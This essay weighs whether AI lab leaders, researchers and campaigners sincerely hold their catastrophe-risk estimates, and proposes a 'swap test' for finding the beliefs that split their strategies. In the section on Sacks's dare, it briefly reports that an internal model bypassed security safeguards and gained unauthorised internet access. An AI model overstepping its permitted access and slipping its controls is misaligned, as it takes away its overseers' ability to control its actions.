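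Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, thinks lab employees are still holding back. He called their July statement on pacing "a far cry from real candor", according to The AI Daily Brief. Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely, which fits the view that employees hold back. By September 2026, Hubinger could say "kill all humans" without losing his job, so the pressure to sound mild had weakened, at least at Anthropic.

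### Fear as marketing

The best-known charge of exaggeration came in October 2025 from David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reported that Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture here means persuading a government to write rules that protect an established company from its competitors. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

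The charge is plausible because warning that a product might end the world also advertises its power, and because a large company can afford the lawyers and testers that safety rules require, while a start-up may not. The timing looked suspicious too. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, pointed out that the September alarm came as AI companies were about to sell shares to the public. But it also came soon after the Hugging Face hack and a sharp acceleration in AI progress, so a sincere person would have become more alarmed at the same time.

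Amodei's proposals only partly support the charge that Anthropic just wants to protect its lead. Mandatory testing would probably burden small developers most, if it applied to them. But his proposed waiting period for new models would restrict Anthropic's research as much as its rivals'.

Sacks has wavered about Anthropic's motive. MRC Free Speech America (2026) reported that in March 2026 he said the company might be acting from ideology rather than a wish to shut out competitors. According to Fortune (2026), he was talking about regulatory capture again by August.

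The computer scientist Cal Newport criticizes the labs' warnings, but he suspects they reflect sincere belief rather than marketing. His *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* argues that the worrying incidents come from one narrow kind of system, AI agents that run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few safety checks. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI could stop developing these agents with "essentially zero impact on their projected revenue". Since he doesn't think money explains why they continue, he guesses that they are driven by an ideology in which superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it.

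Newport accepts that the fear is sincere but denies that it is well founded. He doesn't believe agents built on language models can become superintelligent by themselves, though he thinks they can do great harm. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, likewise calls Coxon's claim preposterous and blames the culture Coxon worked in.

If Newport is right that the labs would lose nothing by giving up long-running agents, his argument also gives serious reason to doubt their sincerity, since people who believed in a 20 percent risk would surely take a harmless precaution. But the labs probably think they would lose something. Much of the automated research behind their recent progress needs agents that can run for a long time, so a lab that gave them up alone might keep this year's customers but lose its place at the frontier.

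### Before there was anything to sell

The usual reply to the charge that AI warnings are marketing is that people in the field gave similar warnings before they had anything to sell. Amodei, Altman and Musk did express worry that early, but it isn't clear that they gave their numerical estimates then.

Amodei writes that he began working on AI's risks in 2016, about five years before he co-founded Anthropic. According to *On AI Doom*, Altman said in 2015 that AI would "probably lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. OpenAI began that December as a nonprofit with no product. Musk, who helped found it, had said in 2014 that AI was probably our biggest existential threat.

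These remarks make it unlikely that the three men invented the fear to sell chatbots, but they support any particular percentage much more weakly. If we take Altman's "probably" literally, he put the risk above 50 percent, but the rest of the sentence suggests he was joking. At the time, he also ran a firm that invested in start-ups, so he already had a reason to make technology sound momentous. The percentages most often quoted for Amodei and Musk date from after both had AI companies to promote.

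Estimates from people with less to gain are better evidence for the numbers. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, conducted before ChatGPT's release, AI researchers gave median estimates of 5 and 10 percent. Hinton gave his estimate of 10 to 20 percent after leaving Google. So estimates of this size don't depend on having a product to sell, although someone who sincerely holds one may still notice that it helps with investors.

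### What the fear has cost

What people have given up is a better test of whether they believe their estimates than what they say. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, meaning become his to keep. Someone who wanted the money could have waited until November to resign. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned OpenAI shares, but he had just accused OpenAI's staff of not taking the stakes seriously, which was unlikely to promote the company.

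His sacrifice is strong evidence that he meant what he wrote. It is weaker evidence of how likely he thought a catastrophe was, since somebody who put the risk at 5 percent might also refuse to help cause one. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he left because he expected the pressure to race would make companies do so.

Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, described a larger, hypothetical sacrifice. He wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1 percent higher chance of survival, and that he expected many colleagues would too. He can't prove it, because nobody can offer him that trade. Even if he is sincere, his statement is weak evidence of how high he thinks the risk is. Cutting the risk from 2 percent to 1 saves as many lives in expectation as cutting it from 50 to 49, so a person with either estimate could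 make the same promise.

Zeteo asked whether Thomas and his colleagues would really burn their equity once Anthropic's share sale had brought in billions. They could give money to safety research, and a large gift would be some evidence of sincerity. But even a large gift would buy far less than a percentage point of safety, so keeping the shares wouldn't show that Thomas was lying.

OpenAI probably sacrificed less by postponing its share sale than it appeared to. On 12 September Altman said that the company would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Three days earlier, Nolan had reported that OpenAI's timetable was already slipping towards the following year. Safety may have been one reason for the delay, or a respectable explanation for a delay that was going to happen anyway.

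Anthropic went ahead with its own sale and listed on 19 November after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Eleven days later, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision.

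Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened. A delay that makes a company more valuable is poor evidence of sincerity, because a company exaggerating the danger would also be glad to announce one. Still, Anthropic could not have been sure how investors would react, and one morning's trading doesn't show what the lost weeks will cost.

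In the same announcement, Anthropic said it had moved dozens of technical staff from building models to alignment, security and monitoring, with no end date, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. These moves are harder to dismiss because skilled researchers are scarce and rivals can use theirs to get ahead. If those people are still working on safety in a year, that will be better evidence than the six weeks.

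### Sacks's dare

On 12 September, Sacks proposed a test by daring Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for government. Critics had made a similar point in July, when lab employees asked the government for help with pacing AI. The AI Daily Brief summed up the most common response as "You could just stop".

Both labs began by launching new models that month, which did not look like a slowdown. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, but only after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Both companies later let in outside evaluators. Anthropic announced its six-week delay and 14-day waiting period on 30 November. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay proposing limits on how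 intelligent AI should become.

Anthropic therefore did what Sacks had asked, though it took eleven weeks and the delay will probably put off dangerous capabilities by only a few days. OpenAI's conduct is weaker evidence. It stopped training in response to a particular failure, which a company worried only about lawsuits might also have done, and its essay was only a proposal.

Sacks's dare was a weak test. He would have called a company a fraud for refusing to slow down alone, even if it refused because it sincerely believed less careful rivals would take its place. A company that was exaggerating could have passed by announcing a short delay. A better test would be whether a lab kept to a precaution after clearly losing customers or the lead because of it, with no new law expected.

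On the whole, the evidence suggests that the researchers are the least likely to be exaggerating. Their private fears seem at least as great as their public ones, and one of them gave up shares. Exaggeration is harder to rule out for the companies, whose sacrifices have been small or ambiguous and who may use a fear that their staff sincerely hold.

### The same questions for campaigners

Campaigners have incentives too, because a frightening number attracts donations and attention, much as it might attract investors to a lab. Some of Coxon's critics suggested that groups that fund AI safety advocacy had influenced him, though paddo found those claims weak. Campaigners may also understate their fears when they want a senator to take them seriously.

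Their careers are the best available evidence of whether they mean what they say. Hinton gave up his job at Google, but he was 75 and could afford to, so his case is weaker evidence. Coxon left a well-paid job at Anthropic and later joined more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters on the day it listed its shares, where he spoke in favour of their call for a ban on recursive self-improvement. We would expect this of someone who believed his own warning.

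People often ask whether campaigners still save for retirement. Most campaigners' finances are private, and even their full bank statements would show less about their estimates than people might expect. A 20 percent chance of extinction within thirty years lowers the expected value of money saved for that long by a fifth, since the saver may not live to use it. This is equivalent to losing about 0.75 percentage points of return each year. At 40 percent, Meindertsma's estimate, the loss is about 1.7 points a year. Many people would still save on those terms, as well as have children and pay off a mortgage. A pension should look pointless only to someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain, since at 99 percent the loss is more than 14 points a year.

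By the same arithmetic, people at the labs can believe in a 20 percent risk of catastrophe and still buy houses.

People's alliances are better evidence of their estimates than their savings are. Someone who expects a catastrophe should be willing to work with almost anyone who could help prevent it. Axios described the early campaign for a slowdown as led by AI sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres. Many of these people disagree about whether AI is even impressive. In September the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", while Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause development. Such a mixed coalition is consistent with a high estimate of the risk, but also with ordinary politics, in which people who dislike the same companies work together for different reasons.

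Campaigners have been less willing to ally themselves with Anthropic. A few days before its shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Some people in that movement had once counted the company as their closest ally, so they probably lost friends and influence by breaking with it. People who want a slowdown have reason to attack the lab that says most about slowing down if they think its reputation for care reassures politicians who would otherwise act, or that a company which claims to share their fears is the one most likely to give way.

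## Finding which difference explains a disagreement

Suppose two people honestly report similar estimates of the risk, but one works at a lab and the other campaigns to stop the lab. They probably disagree about several other things, many of which may not affect what they do. We can find the disagreements that matter with a swap test, in which we give one person the other's belief on a single point, keep everything else the same, and see whether the first person's strategy changes. If it does, that belief is a crux, meaning a belief or value that would change a person's strategy if it changed.

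### Swapping Ann's and Ben's beliefs

Ann, the invented safety researcher, expects to cut the overall risk by 0.95 percentage points if she works at a lab and by 0.1 if she campaigns for a pause. The table shows what happens when she adopts beliefs from Ben, the invented campaigner.

| What Ann takes from Ben | Gain from campaigning | Gain from lab work | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.95 | Lab |
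| A pause is 25% likely | 0.1 | 0.75 | Lab |
| Campaigning adds 5 points to the chance of a pause | 0.5 | 0.95 | Lab |
| A pause cuts the risk by 20 points | 0.2 | 0.95 | Lab |
| Lab work cuts the no-pause risk by only 0.2 points | 0.1 | 0.19 | Lab |
| Both the 5-point campaigning effect and the 20-point cut | 1.0 | 0.95 | Campaign |

No single belief explains the disagreement between Ann and Ben. They differ about lab work, which Ben rates lower, and about campaigning and a pause. Ann would switch to campaigning if she adopted Ben's views on any two of these subjects, but not if she adopted only one. For example, his view of campaigning would multiply her gain from campaigning by five, and his view of a pause would double it. She needs a tenfold increase for campaigning to be the better choice, so neither view is enough alone, but the two together are. Likewise, Ben would join a lab if he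 adopted Ann's views on any two of the three subjects, but not if he adopted only one.

In this example, Ann and Ben could agree on the chance of a pause and still have no reason to change jobs. In real life, though, beliefs tend to change together. If Ann learned that China was ready to negotiate, she would probably raise her estimates of both the chance of a pause and what campaigning could achieve.

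Whether a belief is a crux also depends on how much it changes. Ben's 5-point campaigning effect isn't enough on its own, but an effect above 9.5 points would be. Carelessly swapping one person's beliefs for the other's can also change the overall estimate. If Ann adopted Ben's two conditional risks, 25 percent without a pause and 5 percent with one, her total would rise to 24 percent and no longer match Ben's. She can accept that a pause cuts the risk by 20 points and keep her total at 20 percent by setting the two risks at 21 and 1 percent.

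Public figures don't supply numbers like these, so the test has to rely on what they have said would change their minds or, if they haven't said, on inferences from their other remarks.

### Hinton and Musk

Hinton and Musk have both put the risk at 10 to 20 percent, but their estimates are comparable only if both mean extinction, because Musk's figure seems to leave out the loss of human control that he expects. Musk has said he couldn't stop AI even if he wanted to, so he might well keep building even if he counted that loss as a catastrophe. This is an inference, but it suggests that his definition of catastrophe doesn't explain why his strategy differs from Hinton's.

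Musk's belief that nobody can stop AI is a more likely explanation for the disagreement. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, divides people who expect catastrophe into those who think the world mostly can't prevent it and those who think the world can but won't. Musk's remarks put him closer to the first group. Hinton is closer to the second, because he expects countries to cooperate eventually and doubts only that they will do it in time.

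If Hinton came to share Musk's view, he would have little reason to sign a call for prohibition except as a protest, though he wouldn't necessarily build AI himself. If Musk came to share Hinton's view, he would lose his main stated excuse for carrying on, and his endorsement of Amodei's slowdown suggests that he might accept some restraint if others did. But he has also more or less accepted the risk, so he might not support a ban unless he also came to share Hinton's lower risk tolerance. These are inferences, and Musk's companies give him a stake in AI that Hinton no longer has.

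### Coxon and Hubinger

Coxon resigned from Anthropic while Hubinger stayed, and we can't tell whether their estimates match. Hubinger's was more than 10 percent. Coxon gave no number, but Axios quotes him as writing that "no other human activity poses this level of danger". That rules out a very low estimate, but it would fit either 10 percent or 60 percent.

If Hubinger had Coxon's old job of making models more capable, he would lose the most obvious justification for staying, so the job may well be his crux. Coxon might still have left if he had Hubinger's job, because his complaints about the company would apply on any team.

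Dozens of Anthropic's technical staff had moved to safety work by the end of November. If Coxon could have done the same but preferred to leave, his decision did not depend on his job and probably depended on his low opinion of the company. The difference between their jobs could then explain why Hubinger stayed but not why Coxon left.

### Amodei and the AI Futures Project

Amodei and the AI Futures Project have the best-documented disagreement about strategy, but their estimates are too far apart to make them a matched pair. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a model of the race between labs, uses the project's figure of a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if development goes at full speed. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes that figure as a worked example and applies it to an irreversible loss of human control. Amodei gave a 25 percent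 chance of things going really badly, with no condition about speed.

A condition like that can make similar views look different, but it can't account for the whole gap here. In the model of the race, the risk falls from 75 percent to 5.8 percent if all the developers follow a common rule. Somebody who accepted both numbers could give an overall estimate of 25 percent only if they thought a full-speed race was about 28 percent likely and a common rule 72 percent likely. Amodei was far less optimistic than that about restraint. Four months after he gave his estimate, he called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable", so he must have thought a race was much safer than the project does.

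To test whether this difference explains their strategies, we can lower the full-speed risk in the same model from 75 percent to 25. The risk under a common rule is then 3.8 percent, so coordination removes about 21 percentage points instead of 69, which is much less but still most of the risk. If Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project adopted Amodei's estimate, he would therefore probably still want an international agreement, though he might be willing to give up less to get one.

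Timing probably doesn't explain the disagreement. In Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), all the project's forecasters expect AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. Amodei, in a passage Lifland quotes, writes that AI may be able to build its own successors without human help "in the near future".

By their own account, both men's strategies depend on what China would do. If Lifland were already certain that the Chinese government would race no matter what, he would have much less reason to pause first. If Amodei thought China would join a verifiable freeze, what he has said would commit him to supporting one, though not to pausing before China did.

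Amodei and Lifland have said less about whether the difficulty of alignment would change their strategies. Lifland thinks building AI safely would take many years, not that it is impossible, so Amodei could accept Lifland's whole view of the problem without meeting his own condition for stopping. If Lifland believed a year or two would be enough, his strategy would depend much less on China, and he might settle for something closer to Amodei's plan.

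### What studies of disagreement have compared

Three hand-picked pairs can't show what usually separates people who share an estimate. To find out, researchers would need to group people by their risk estimate, then look within each group for other differences between those who favour different strategies. None of the following studies reports that comparison, though several collected some of the necessary data.

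Most research on disagreement compares people who are worried with people who aren't. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first posted in December 2025) used several language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. Of the 1,943 conclusions found, 209 were about existential risk, including 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic ones. The study paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different speaker. Of the 9,182 pairs, 7,526 were contradictory, meaning that nobody could consistently hold both conclusions.

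The guests who disagreed about existential risk differed mostly over forecasts and what causes what, and much less over values. For example, Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about things like how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from its failures.

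Koçak and colleagues also separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if a root were resolved, which resembles a swap test. But they studied people's opinions about the risk, and two people could resolve every root disagreement about the risk and still choose different strategies. Differences in values might also be harder to detect. Speakers left 42.5 percent of their value judgements unstated, compared with about 9 percent of their factual claims, so the language models had to infer many of the value judgements. Human coders checked the results for a sample of thirty speakers.

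In an older experiment, published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute brought the opposing sides together in an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Koçak and colleagues write that it took months of structured discussion among small groups of experts and did little to bring their views closer together. Its results also suggested that the two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and their ideas about intelligence and control. But the participants disagreed about the size of the risk, so the experiment can't explain why people who agree about that choose different strategies.

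Events have since tested some of the forecasts that such disagreements depend on. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it the most. That should make people trust superforecasters less on the speed of AI progress, but it is weaker evidence about catastrophe, since AI can advance quickly without causing one.

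Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, did ask about strategy. Field emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience and got 111 responses. The respondents fell into two broad clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. They rated their agreement that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 1.8 among those who thought nobody should ever build AI better at science than the best human scientists, and 3.4 among those who wanted it soon.

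People who trusted the off switch tended to want advanced AI sooner. But they presumably also thought catastrophe less likely, and this comparison doesn't hold the estimate of risk constant. Only 10 percent of those surveyed responded, so they may also be unrepresentative.

Surveys about the pace of AI have a different problem because they can combine distinct positions in one total. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That total doesn't show whether those researchers mostly wanted pacing or a halt, which is the point on which Amodei and Lifland differ.

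The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a much larger survey, which asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most. According to Tech Brew (2025), four in ten said that AI shouldn't be developed as quickly as possible, while 29 percent said it should. Just over half thought that research would inevitably lead to AI as capable as people at most tasks. Someone who believes this will probably doubt that one lab's restraint would achieve much. But asking people what worries them most doesn't give a probability, so the answers can't be used to match people by their estimates.

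The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, came closer by asking national security professionals to compare the probability of an AI catastrophe with the level at which they would stop pushing to maintain American leadership in AI. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61 percent of respondents put the probability at or above that level. IST's *AI and the Future of National Security* gives the survey dates as 30 April to 15 July 2026, so most or all of the responses came before that summer's worst incidents.

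Answers to this question depend on both a respondent's risk estimate and their risk tolerance. One respondent might estimate the risk at 5 percent and accept only 2 percent, while another might estimate it at 30 percent and accept 20 percent, and both would be among the 61 percent. To separate estimates from tolerance, IST would need to publish how the two varied together. Even with that data, the survey would not cover the people who decide whether to build AI.

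Other researchers have asked for conditional estimates, which a swap test needs. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030, and thought several would still have at least a 10 percent chance after practical precautions. However, a loss of $100 billion, which is very far from extinction, was enough to count as a catastrophe.

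In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a later project by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts' forecasts implied that the risk of a deadly global catastrophe from AI would be five times higher if AI advanced rapidly than if it advanced slowly. Optimists and pessimists agreed that speed adds danger because it leaves society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. That disagreement could greatly affect strategy, since people who expect such warnings have more reason to wait for them before supporting a pause.

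A study that matched people by their estimates would need a large but feasible sample. The AI Impacts survey had 2,778 respondents, and Field notes that roughly 40 percent of those surveyed saw more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome. A survey of that size could compare hundreds of people with similar estimates if it also asked what they thought a pause would achieve, how likely a pause was, and what they wanted companies to do. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes surveying American and Chinese experts about the risks and how to address them. Asking what each group would do if the other country stopped would be directly relevant to the disagreement between Amodei and Lifland.

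### When the job comes before the belief

The swap test assumes that people choose a strategy because of their beliefs, but their strategy can also shape their beliefs. Somebody might join a lab because the work is interesting and well paid, and only later decide that a pause is hopeless and that their own work makes a difference. Persuading them that a pause was feasible would not make them leave, because their pessimism about it was not why they stayed.

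Campaigners can acquire convenient beliefs in the same way, and people on both sides can do so without lying. A person who has spent three years organising for a treaty, and whose friends are all doing the same, would find it painful to conclude that China will never sign.

Field found large differences between jobs. On the same five-point scale, AI safety researchers averaged 1.57 when asked whether people overstate catastrophic risks, compared with 3.57 for engineers and researchers in industry. This gap could arise because jobs shape beliefs, because worried people choose to work on safety, or because safety researchers have read more about the subject. The safety researchers' average scores are also all exact sevenths, which suggests that only seven of them answered, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came through a single fellowship in Cambridge.

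Working at a lab clearly doesn't prevent people from changing their views. The 1,171 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for the tools to slow their own industry down, and Amodei came to support a slowdown while running Anthropic. But neither change of mind required anyone to give up their job. Amodei has kept the beliefs that justify Anthropic's existence, as we would expect if his position influenced him or if those beliefs were correct.

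People inside labs may also believe different things because they know more. Todd found that the heads of AI companies had been only a little too optimistic about the speed of progress, while most outsiders had expected it to be slower than it was. Seeing unreleased models probably helped the company heads. It would help much less with predicting what the Chinese government will do or judging whether a lab has made its rivals safer. Many people at labs base their choice to stay on their beliefs about those two questions, and nobody has scored their forecasts on either.

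To separate these explanations, researchers would need to record people's beliefs before they join a lab or a campaign, at regular intervals afterwards, and again after they leave. Suppose future lab staff put the chance of a coordinated pause at 12 percent before they start, and future campaigners put it at 18 percent. Two years later, the figures are 5 and 25 percent. The gap has grown from 6 points to 20, so 14 points of it appeared after they joined.

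Some of those 14 points might still reflect honest learning. Researchers could check by including questions whose answers will soon be known, such as whether China will agree to joint work on inspections within a year. If lab staff became more accurate as they became more pessimistic, they probably learned something; if not, their surroundings are the more likely cause. The answers would have to be anonymous, because people who leave a lab may only be saying aloud what they already thought.

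People usually choose their jobs, so even good records would leave some doubt about what changed their minds. Staff whom a company reassigns would provide a better test. Before Anthropic next moves engineers into safety work, it could ask them and similar colleagues who are staying where they are how much they think such work reduces the risk, then ask both groups again six months later. If only the engineers who moved had become much more confident in safety work, their new jobs would probably be the reason. Labs could also ask everyone who resigns which one belief would have had to be different for them to stay, and compare the answer with what that person wrote on the day they joined.
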